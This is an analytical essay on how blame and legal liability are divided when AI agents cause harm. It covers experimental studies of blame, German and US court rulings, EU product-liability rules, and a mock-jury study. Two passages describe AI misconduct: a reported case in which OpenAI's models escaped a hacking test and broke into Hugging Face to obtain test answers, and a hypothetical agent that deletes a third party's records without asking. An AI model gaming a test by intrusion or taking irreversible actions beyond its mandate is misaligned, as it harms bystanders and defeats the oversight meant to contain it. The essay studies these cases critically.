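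The fifth study gives better evidence of a machine taking blame from a person. Brown does nothing different, yet he receives 28 points, and the difference is statistically significant even against the lower baseline of 45. But the drop may simply reflect the number of parties. Participants in the fourth and fifth studies rated three parties instead of two, and Brown's score fell both times. People may spread blame over everyone and everything they are asked to rate, even when they don't have to. Carro and Lagnado propose a similar redistribution of responsibility across the parts. If so, the effect isn't specific to adding another person, since adding a second piece of software also reduces a person's blame.

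V would want to know whether describing GenAIZ as a planner plus a file tool would also make people blame Z Inc. less. The fifth study doesn't test this because it leaves out the developer, but the fourth offers some reassurance. The developer scored 82 points when the AI chose the hacking and 78 when Brown ordered it, although the AI's score was 19 points higher when it chose. If blaming the AI reduced blame on the company, the developer's score should have been lower in the version where the AI chose. The comparison is imperfect because the developer's conduct also differs. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway to beat competitors. Still, participants read that the AI had decided "autonomously", and this did not visibly lower the developer's score.

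Carro and Lagnado go too far when they say that these results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. The scores show that people will find somebody to blame, but not that anybody deserves it. Believers in the gap can reply that they worry about exactly this, that people will blame somebody even when nobody deserves it.

### A general and two pilots

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends the aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs the soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how responsible the pilot and the general were on separate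 seven-point scales. The general gave the same order in both versions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the machine pilot, EMEX2, less morally responsible than the human pilot, Woods. EMEX2's average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, but in Japan it was too close to the middle to tell. In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible for sending EMEX2 than for sending Woods. Replacing the human pilot with a machine therefore shifted blame toward the general, but average responsibility across pilot and general did not differ detectably between the versions.

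Kneer and Christen nevertheless write that people partly exculpate commanders who work with autonomous systems. They seem to mean that the general who sent EMEX2 still received less blame than Woods did for dropping the bomb. I wouldn't call that leniency, because Woods chose to kill men who had surrendered, whereas the general ordered a strike on a factory. But replacing Woods with a machine did remove the person participants blamed most, and the general did not take on all of that blame. An organisation that replaces its staff with AI agents may find that no individual attracts as much anger as an employee would have, even if people think worse of its managers than before.

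According to Kneer and Christen, a 2022 experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl did find that superiors could evade punishment more when they delegated tasks to machines than to people. This need not contradict the results about General Smith, since people can hold someone more responsible and still punish him no more, or even less. In the earlier experiment on selfish behaviour after AI advice, ratings of responsibility were also a poor guide to punishment, which may matter more to a company than the ratings do.

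### Anger that never reaches the company

A company can also escape blame without anyone blaming its machine. Bigman and colleagues found that people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did, and were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. People saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's decision, and that was enough to reduce the company's blame even if none passed to the algorithm. These results are therefore not displacement in the strict sense.

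Lima and colleagues found that a sexist explanation from a hiring system raised blame for the people and companies involved. This seems to be the reverse of what Bigman and colleagues found, but the studies made different comparisons. Lima and colleagues compared a sexist algorithm with one that gave a more acceptable reason, while Bigman and colleagues compared a sexist algorithm with a sexist human. A company may therefore attract more blame when its software discriminates than when its software is merely strict, but less than when its manager discriminates.

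Part of that drop in outrage is fair. If nobody at the company wanted to keep women out, it would be unfitting to resent them for malice. But the company may have used the software for years without checking whom it rejected, and that can express indifference. People who stop looking for a bigot should then ask whether the company checked the software's decisions, and the weaker outrage suggests that many don't.

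Kneer and Christen cite a 2018 study by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti, which used real incidents, as evidence that people judge AI agents less harshly than humans. The study also found that when a story contained a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, the programmer or the users. This suggests that people who read only about a machine's bad behaviour may not connect it to the people or organisation behind it. It doesn't show that blaming the AI reduced blame on the others, since participants might have judged them the same way if they had thought the AI blameless.

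Carro and Lagnado also cite Joo's 2024 paper, whose title includes the words "It's the AI's fault, not mine", for the finding that people who see a mind in an AI hold humans less accountable. They leave out that blame for the company fell only when participants had to divide blame. Even if the effect results only from that division, it matters because some real decisions also require dividing blame. For example, if Z Inc. sets aside one sum for compensation and asks an adviser to work out each party's share of the fault, giving the agent a human-sounding name could save the company money.

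### Judging one's own part

The participants in these experiments mostly had nothing to gain from their judgement, whereas U may have less to explain the more V blames GenAIZ. V might also rather think about a reckless agent than about two unanswered emails.

Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian studied this kind of motive in 2024, in three studies with 1,259 participants. In their stories, a human and an AI system both contributed to a wrong. Participants judged the human more leniently and gave the AI more responsibility when they imagined themselves as the human than when the human was someone else. In the third study, they were also more lenient toward members of their own group. The bias did not reliably appear when the outcome was good.

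The AI did the same thing whoever the human was, so its conduct cannot explain why participants held it more responsible in their own case. This is good evidence of bias, but weaker evidence that blaming the AI causes people's leniency toward themselves. People may first decide that they did nothing very bad and then look for a way to justify that conclusion, and the AI happens to be available. Without an AI, they might have blamed a colleague or bad luck.

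People don't always use the machine as an excuse. In the mushroom experiments by Leichtmann and colleagues, participants blamed themselves more when they thought they could have spotted the app's mistake. Still, whoever judges V's case should give little weight to either U's or V's opinion of GenAIZ. U's account of what he typed and what he knew is more useful, because other people can check it against the logs.

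### The nearest human operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied failures in which too much blame falls on a person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which he had limited control, but this harms the operator and protects the technical system's reputation.

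One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed, yet much of the blame fell on them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the plane. They made serious errors, but the phrase "pilot error" leaves out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude before they suddenly had to do it.

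The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is a less clear-cut case. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, the company testing the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board faulted Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor oversight of its operators. Vasquez was at fault, so she deserved at least some of the blame, but Uber should have received more of it.

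Some of the experiments fit Elish's account. People held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, and Brown received 49 points for a conversation in which he asked for nothing. The fourth hacking study fits it less well. The developer in that story says users are expected to supervise the AI continuously and attentively, in effect trying to make Brown the crumple zone, but participants gave him 36 points and the developer 82. They knew about the skipped tests, though, which people often don't know about in the first days after an accident, when the operator may be the only human they have heard of.

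U is the obvious person to blame in V's case. Z Inc. could argue that he handed over the password, failed to mention V's files and did not watch what GenAIZ was doing. Even if this is true, watching would have done little good if the agent deleted months of records before anyone could object. Whether U deserves blame for failing to supervise depends on what GenAIZ showed him and whether he could have stopped it in time.

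### "Gone rogue"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) attributed the phrase "went rogue" to the company. The Hill, quoted in Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, also wrote that OpenAI had revealed that some of its agents "went rogue".

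The word does not appear in the company's written statement. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The company did acknowledge one human choice, which was to run the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It also promised stricter controls and better monitoring. But the statement contains no apology and does not call any decision a mistake, and its account of the break-in is almost entirely about what the models did.

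Several critics said that such language protects the company. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, told the Associated Press that describing an agent as acting on its own shields OpenAI from some criticism (O'Brien, 2026, *Unprecedented*). "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the description a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models seem "extremely powerful and unstoppable" (AI Now Institute, *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*). Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's later description of the agents as a civilisation and a conspiracy, which Olson thought distracted from human failures at OpenAI.

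Cools and Khlaaf both support their case by playing down the models' autonomy. Cools said the AI had "followed specific instructions", and Khlaaf said the models have no autonomy or intent of the kind the framing suggests. They don't need this claim, and it is the easiest part of their case to attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told O'Brien that the system did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implies. Someone can agree with Shea-Blymyer and Platformer and still hold OpenAI responsible, because a company that knows its system may find its own route to a goal has more reason to contain it and watch it.

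Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes two experts who disagreed about the word but both criticised OpenAI's handling of the agent. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the word, saying that the agent was asked to do something and did it by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it in the narrow sense that the agent's behaviour had veered far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. He added that this did not mean the model had developed malicious goals. Woodward thought that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless", and Hobbhahn said of OpenAI, "You have to be able to contain it."

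The word "rogue" leaves out facts that someone judging OpenAI would need. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American he was surprised that the company had apparently not been monitoring agents' whole sequences of actions, which he thought should be standard. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert followed on July 19. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI admitted in its August technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". People are answerable for monitoring and response, but the word "rogue" gives readers no reason to ask about either.

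It is uncertain whether the wording lowered blame for OpenAI, because the critics predicted an effect on readers but had not measured it. A researcher could test this by showing two groups the same article, one under the headline "OpenAI's models went rogue" and the other under "OpenAI failed to contain its models", and asking how much blame the company deserves. The hacking experiments offer a small hint. In the version where an AI orders Brown to break into the accounts, Carro and Lagnado call the AI "the rogue AI system", and participants still gave Brown 87 points and the AI 57. No otherwise identical version left out "rogue", so this can't isolate the word's effect, but it evidently did not clear Brown.

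OpenAI's case also received unusual publicity. Within two days of the disclosure, the Associated Press quoted experts who explained which human decisions had made the break-in possible. Participants in the fourth hacking study had the same kind of information, and they blamed the developer more than the AI. V can't count on similar coverage, because if Z Inc. told a trade newsletter that GenAIZ had gone rogue on a shop's server, probably nobody would write a follow-up about the missing request for consent.

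### Who loses blame

Blame on users falls least when they ask for the harm. Brown received between 87 and 93 points of blame whenever he ordered the hacking, whether the story included a careless developer or a machine in two parts. Adding another party to the story is much more likely to reduce blame on a user like U, who made an innocent request and let the agent decide how to carry it out. Some of that reduction may be justified, because U made fewer of the choices that led to the harm.

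A company keeps most of its blame when people know what it did wrong and judge it separately from the machine. It is more likely to escape blame when people hear only about the machine, when the wrong would have looked malicious if an employee had done it, or when people have to divide a fixed amount of blame between the two. The evidence so far doesn't show that blaming a machine usually reduces the blame on its maker, but it does give companies a reason to talk about the machine's behaviour and say little about their own decisions.

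Someone judging V's case can check for displacement by replacing GenAIZ with an ordinary clean-up script. Suppose Z Inc. had sold U a script that deleted old order records without asking for consent, and it had wiped the same files. Hardly anyone would blame the script, and the lack of a consent step would look like the company's failure. GenAIZ's behaviour was harder to predict, which may excuse Z Inc. to some extent. But if Z Inc. seems less to blame only because GenAIZ appears to have made a decision, blame that belongs to the company has shifted to GenAIZ.

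## Assigning legal liability for harm done by an AI system

If V brings a civil claim for his $100,000, the court will decide who bears the loss, and it can do that without deciding whether he may resent anyone. The law sometimes makes people pay even though they did nothing wrong. In November 1905 a storm caught a steamship at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. Casting off would have been reckless, so the crew kept the ship tied up, and the waves drove it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. The dock's owners were entitled to the money even though they had no reason to resent anyone.

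Someone can also deserve resentment without being liable. A man who watches a stranger drown when he could have thrown her a rope deserves resentment, but in most American states he owes her family nothing, because the law imposes no general duty to rescue. So V can't infer from GenAIZ's exemption, or from the absence of ill will at Z Inc., whether he will get his money back. He has to show that his loss falls under a ground of liability. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, he also has to bring his claim against a person or company, since an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. The main grounds in American law are as follows.

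| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Must the defendant have been careless? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and the breach caused harm of a foreseeable kind | Yes |
| Strict product liability | The defendant supplied a product with a defect, and the defect caused injury or damage to property | No, though the test for some defects comes close |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a legal wrong while doing the employer's work | No, but the employee must have done wrong |

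### Negligence

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Nguyen and colleagues taught their mock jurors to look for an act that a careful party would have avoided, without which the harm would probably not have happened, and which foreseeably leads to harm of that sort. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable observer could have foreseen, regardless of what the defendant knew. This is one reason a person may be negligent without deserving resentment. The law compares a trainee with a competent worker, so it can find her negligent even if she did her honest best at a job beyond her ability.

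American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison of costs. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Suppose GenAIZ wrongly wipes a business's records once in every 10,000 jobs, and the average loss is $100,000, so the expected loss is $10 per job. A consent request that prevented nine in ten of these losses would save $9 per job. If it took 20 cents' worth of the user's time, leaving it out would be negligent.

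The agent's unpredictability is a weak defense against this claim. The probability covers every way GenAIZ might wipe records it should have kept, so V needn't show that anyone could have predicted it would apply a rule about food complaints to an electronics shop. But the deletion of his files shows only that he was harmed, so to establish a breach of duty he has to identify something that people at Z Inc. did or failed to do, such as leaving out the consent request or testing too little.

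Z Inc. would rely on the stipulation that it had no duty to check who owned the files, but that does not answer V's complaint that GenAIZ should have asked before taking an irreversible step. Asking would not have been a heavy burden, unlike checking ownership on every server. Z Inc. has a stronger argument on causation, because U had no technical skills and might well have agreed if GenAIZ had asked whether it could delete old order data to free up space. V would have to prove that a reasonable request would have described the data clearly enough to make U stop, or at least ask V first.

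V's claim against U is weaker. A reasonable restaurant owner with no technical skills, whose neighbour had promised to manage the server properly, would hardly have expected that a request to speed up his website could destroy the neighbour's business records.

Even a careful company will cause some losses. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care in using agents can't remove the risk to third parties. In the example above, GenAIZ would still wipe someone's records once in every 100,000 jobs after Z Inc. added the consent request. If Z Inc. had taken every other reasonable precaution too, those victims would recover nothing from it.

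### Strict product liability

Strict product liability is meant for victims like these. Justice Roger Traynor gave its best-known early defence in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 case in which an exploding bottle had injured a waitress's hand. The Supreme Court of California inferred that the bottler had been negligent and decided for her. Traynor agreed with the result but argued that the maker should pay even without negligence, since it could guard against the danger and spread the cost among its customers, while the waitress could do neither. California adopted the rule in 1963, and most other states followed.

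A claimant has to show that the product was defective when it left the maker's control and that the defect caused the harm. A product can be defective because one unit departs from its intended design, because the design is unreasonably dangerous, or because the product lacks an adequate warning. V would do best to argue that the design was defective, since every customer gets the same GenAIZ and a rare bad deletion is hard to describe as one faulty unit.

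Many states would require V to propose a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. In this case, he can propose a consent request, which Z Inc. could easily have built. But asking whether a safer design was reasonable is nearly the same as asking whether the company was negligent, so strict liability for a design is less strict than the name suggests. V's main advantage under strict liability is that he can focus on the product and leave aside who at Z Inc. knew what.

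V also faces obstacles that the waitress did not. Courts disagree over whether software is a product, especially when customers use it over the internet. And the rule covers harm to people and their property, but usually not lost profits alone. He would have to argue that his deleted records were property, which is unsettled, and that damage to them caused his lost profits. Many courts similarly limit negligence claims for purely financial losses.

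### An employer's liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them carefully. The employer may be liable even when the conduct was unexpected. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and damaged it, although his company had instructed him in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he had been doing its work, though badly.

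If GenAIZ were a human technician employed by Z Inc., this would be V's easiest claim. Z Inc. would have to pay because a competent technician would have asked before wiping months of records, and this one wiped them without asking while doing his job for Z Inc. U would not have to pay, since a customer who hires a repair firm isn't normally liable for the firm's mistakes.

The law doesn't yet treat GenAIZ like the technician. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a legal wrong committed by someone else, and a system that is not a legal person cannot commit one. Some scholars, including Anat Lior, have therefore proposed an analogy with employment. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) likewise argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He reasons that a company that would be liable for errors by human writers it hired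 should also be liable when an AI system writes instead.

The analogy would spare V much of the work of reconstructing design decisions. A jury could instead compare the deletion with what a careful technician would have done, which ordinary people can judge. The analogy works best when a company puts a chatbot on its own website, as in most of Schneier's examples. In V's case, Z Inc. supplied and ran GenAIZ, but U put it to work on the server, and each could say that the other was the employer.

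### "The AI did it"

Air Canada tried a similar defence. Its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation.

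Schneier writes that the airline described the bot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument, which the tribunal called remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had to take reasonable care to ensure the website was accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how weak this defence is when a company has chosen to speak to customers through a machine.

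California has since ruled out the defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a Californian court, Z Inc. therefore couldn't escape liability by saying that GenAIZ chose the files by itself, which is the excuse that "gone rogue" suggests in the press.

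But the statute creates no new ground of liability. V would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Z Inc., for example, could argue that nobody could have foreseen such a deletion or that V should have labelled his files.

Companies that can't blame an AI system have more reason to blame each other. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law, which replaced the state's AI Act, that divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies to claims under state antidiscrimination law about important decisions that certain automated systems materially influenced. Such a rule could affect a claimant like the woman in the experiments by Lima and colleagues, whom a hiring system rejected because of her sex, but not V, because nobody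 discriminated against him.

### Google's words or someone else's

Google has made a different argument in Germany, that its AI's statements came from other people's websites. In January 2026, a search for a publishing company's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes to accompany search results. The summary began with "Yes" and accused the company of subscription traps and of billing people after phone calls that never took place. It also connected the company with other firms, although none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

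The publisher and a related company sued. On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop spreading most of these claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts treat a search engine that lists links as an indirect contributor to any harm, liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich ruling depended on treating Google as directly responsible for the overview instead.

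The court counted the AI's independence against Google. The overview had its own wording and structure, and made statements that appeared in none of its sources. The court described these as the AI's own statements, but attributed them to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by further research.

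The court was also concerned that the publishers might otherwise have nobody to sue. The websites had never made the false statements, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore a complaint that took some effort to check. By holding Google directly liable, the court avoided a gap in legal protection that closely resembles the responsibility gap philosophers discuss.

The judgment supports only limited conclusions about liability. The publishers sought an interim order to stop the statements. German law does not require fault for such an order, but it normally requires intent or negligence for damages. The publishers had complained to Google before suing, and the court left open whether Google must check a statement before anyone complains. According to Xpert.Digital (2026), Google has announced that it will appeal.

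Other German courts have ruled similarly. Vetrugno lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, though the Hamm decision can still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports a later one from Aachen. Google's AI Mode had attributed another former professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor, and Google refused to act when the doctor complained. The court barred the false answers in an interim order. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". That goes too far because the higher courts have yet to decide, but none of the courts discussed here accepted the system's independence as an excuse.

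### Who acts when an agent acts

An American appeals court reached what looks like the opposite result. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. After telling Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. The act covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization.

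In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (August 4, 2026), Judge Milan D. Smith held for a Ninth Circuit panel that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and so cannot itself access anything in the legal sense. On the facts before the panel, the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity did not, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The panel therefore lifted an order that had barred the assistant from the site.

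Amazon had argued that the assistant acted autonomously and that its actions belonged to Perplexity, whose servers directed it. Perplexity replied that software has no intent apart from the user's. The panel favoured Perplexity partly because the act is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve real ambiguity in such statutes in the defendant's favour. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

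If the same reasoning governed V's case, U would count as having deleted the files, and Z Inc. would only have supplied the tool. But Judge Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that includes negligence, for what the assistant does. He also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be the one gaining access. V would complain that Z Inc. built a dangerous tool, and that complaint doesn't depend on who was using it.

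The ruling doesn't apply well to agents that break into systems nobody asked them to enter. Mike Masnick of Techdirt discussed it alongside the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He reported a general view that the hacking law probably doesn't cover the intrusions, partly because it requires intent and no human had decided to break in. By contrast, Robert Morris was convicted over a computer worm that he himself wrote and released in 1988.

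The worry about gaps is justified in criminal law. A human hacker who breaks into a company's systems could be committing a crime, but if an AI agent does the same thing unasked, perhaps nobody has the state of mind that the crime requires. This resembles Danaher's retribution gap, since it concerns punishment. The company could still sue for negligence, for which carelessness is enough.

### New rules in the European Union

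The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products. The new directive makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems, even when customers use them online. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so not having expected it is a weak defence in Europe. A manufacturer can avoid liability if the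 scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed that defence.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it doesn't comply. They can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

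None of this would help V, because the directive covers lost data only if it isn't used for professional purposes. If GenAIZ had deleted V's family photographs from the same server, he could claim the cost of recovering them, but he can't claim for his order records.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. In fault-based claims, it would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output, the link that someone in V's position would find hardest to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A business owner in the EU whose records an agent deletes must therefore rely mainly on contracts and national fault-based law.

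### Deaths and a shooting

The best-known American lawsuits concern what chatbots said to people. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury or appeals court tested the judge's reasoning in her case.

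The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In November, OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that he had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. AB 316 does not bar such arguments about causation and the user's own conduct.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers another suit, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, and OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

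American law usually doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI is not its users' therapist, but its argument about duty treats the company as a bystander who failed to step in, whereas the claimant alleges that its product made the danger worse. The law treats failing to rescue someone differently from adding to the danger, so much depends on what ChatGPT wrote.

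If the gunman described his plans in the chat, the system processed them, but perhaps no employee read them, so the company may not have known about them in the legal sense. The Air Canada tribunal attributed a chatbot's statements to the company that used it, but it doesn't follow that a company knows everything its users type. A rule to that effect would push companies to monitor private conversations closely. But ignorance is a poor excuse for a company that had good reason to look for signs of violence and chose not to. Foreseeability in negligence requires only that harm of this kind was a foreseeable result of how the company built and supervised its product, not that the company knew of one man's plan.

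VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, wrote in October that the legal fights over AI were still in discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence, and heading toward juries. They think AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, because a chatbot's answers are not users' posts.

### How strict the law should be

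In autumn 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents. Other proposals would reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems.

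The economic case for strict liability starts from the losses that remain after a company has taken reasonable care. After Z Inc. adds the consent request, GenAIZ still causes an expected loss of $1 per job. Under negligence law Z Inc. pays none of it, so it has no financial reason to look for unusual precautions that might cut the risk further, or to turn down jobs that aren't worth the danger. Under strict liability it pays the dollar and will probably raise its price. A user who values a job at 50 cents will then do without it, which is the right result if the job costs other people a dollar.

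Schneier argues that if a company is liable for its staff's mistakes but not for its AI system's, it has a reason to replace its staff with the AI even if the AI is no better. Victims also need compensation whether or not anyone was careless, and a company can insure against such losses more easily than a shopkeeper can.

The case for limiting liability is that companies that pay for every harm but receive only part of the benefit may hold back products that would leave people better off overall. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point when it said that barring Perplexity's assistant would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology. Schneier concedes that the Munich ruling, if it stands, could be devastating for AI Overviews. He cites tests that found mistakes about 10% of the time and calculates that this would mean 16,000 wrong summaries every second, a figure that assumes every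 Google search produces an overview. He accepts that most errors do no harm, but even a tiny share of harmful ones could lead to a great many claims.

Others want users to bear more responsibility. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the Ninth Circuit's decision because it believes that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. A person who tells an agent to break into a bank should certainly not be able to shift liability to the agent's maker. The argument is weaker for someone like U, who could not have known what the agent would do, while Z Inc. could have found out by testing. It has some force against V, who would have less reason to turn on his backups if he could always be compensated for his whole loss. Courts can address that by reducing his damages for carelessness, without excusing Z Inc.

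Liability's effect on speech is a harder problem. A company that may have to pay for any harmful answer has a reason to make its chatbot refuse whole subjects, including ones on which people need help. The company may also say less in public about its system's dangers. VandeHei and Allen warn that the companies most honest about risk create the most evidence against themselves, and expect those companies' lawyers to push for less candour. American evidence law offers partial protection. In federal courts, V could not prove negligence or a defect by showing that Z Inc. added a consent request after the deletion. But that rule covers only later repairs, and a memo from before the deletion warning that GenAIZ might wipe customers' files would probably be V's best evidence.

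Strict liability is easiest to defend when an agent deletes, buys or breaks into something and harms a bystander who never chose to use the agent. The speech objection hardly applies in such cases, and the bystander had little chance to take precautions. V is close to that position, though he ignored two emails, which counts against him. The case for strict liability is weaker when a chatbot gives information and an adult decides what to do with it. Negligence seems the better standard in those cases.

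The senators also want criminal liability, which needs a separate defence. Making Z Inc. pay for an accident need not imply that anyone there behaved badly, but a conviction for a serious crime condemns the person convicted. It should therefore require some malice or disregard on that person's part, as resentment does, and an AI agent's unexpected act is not evidence of either.

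## Dividing fault when the machine cannot be liable

If V sues both Z Inc. and U, the jury may have to divide the fault among all three. It usually does this in percentages that add up to 100, which help settle who pays what. GenAIZ gets no percentage because it cannot be a defendant. A juror who thinks GenAIZ was mostly to blame must assign that blame to someone else or leave it out, and nobody can tell from her verdict which she did.

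Nguyen and colleagues ran a mock-jury experiment to test how jurors divide fault when an AI system cannot be liable. They use the term "blame leakage" for fault that jurors first assign to the system and then, once they can no longer assign it fault, move to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed it.

### One case, judged twice

The researchers recruited 199 Americans through the survey site Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four cases, and in every case the victim lost $100,000. One was V's case. In another, a fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used them to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In the third, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI system's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the system's warning to see a doctor. In the last, an editor uploaded an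 author's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The company behind the system used uploads for training by default, and other users later extracted long passages of the novel.

In the first phase, after training in what the law counts as fault, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three.

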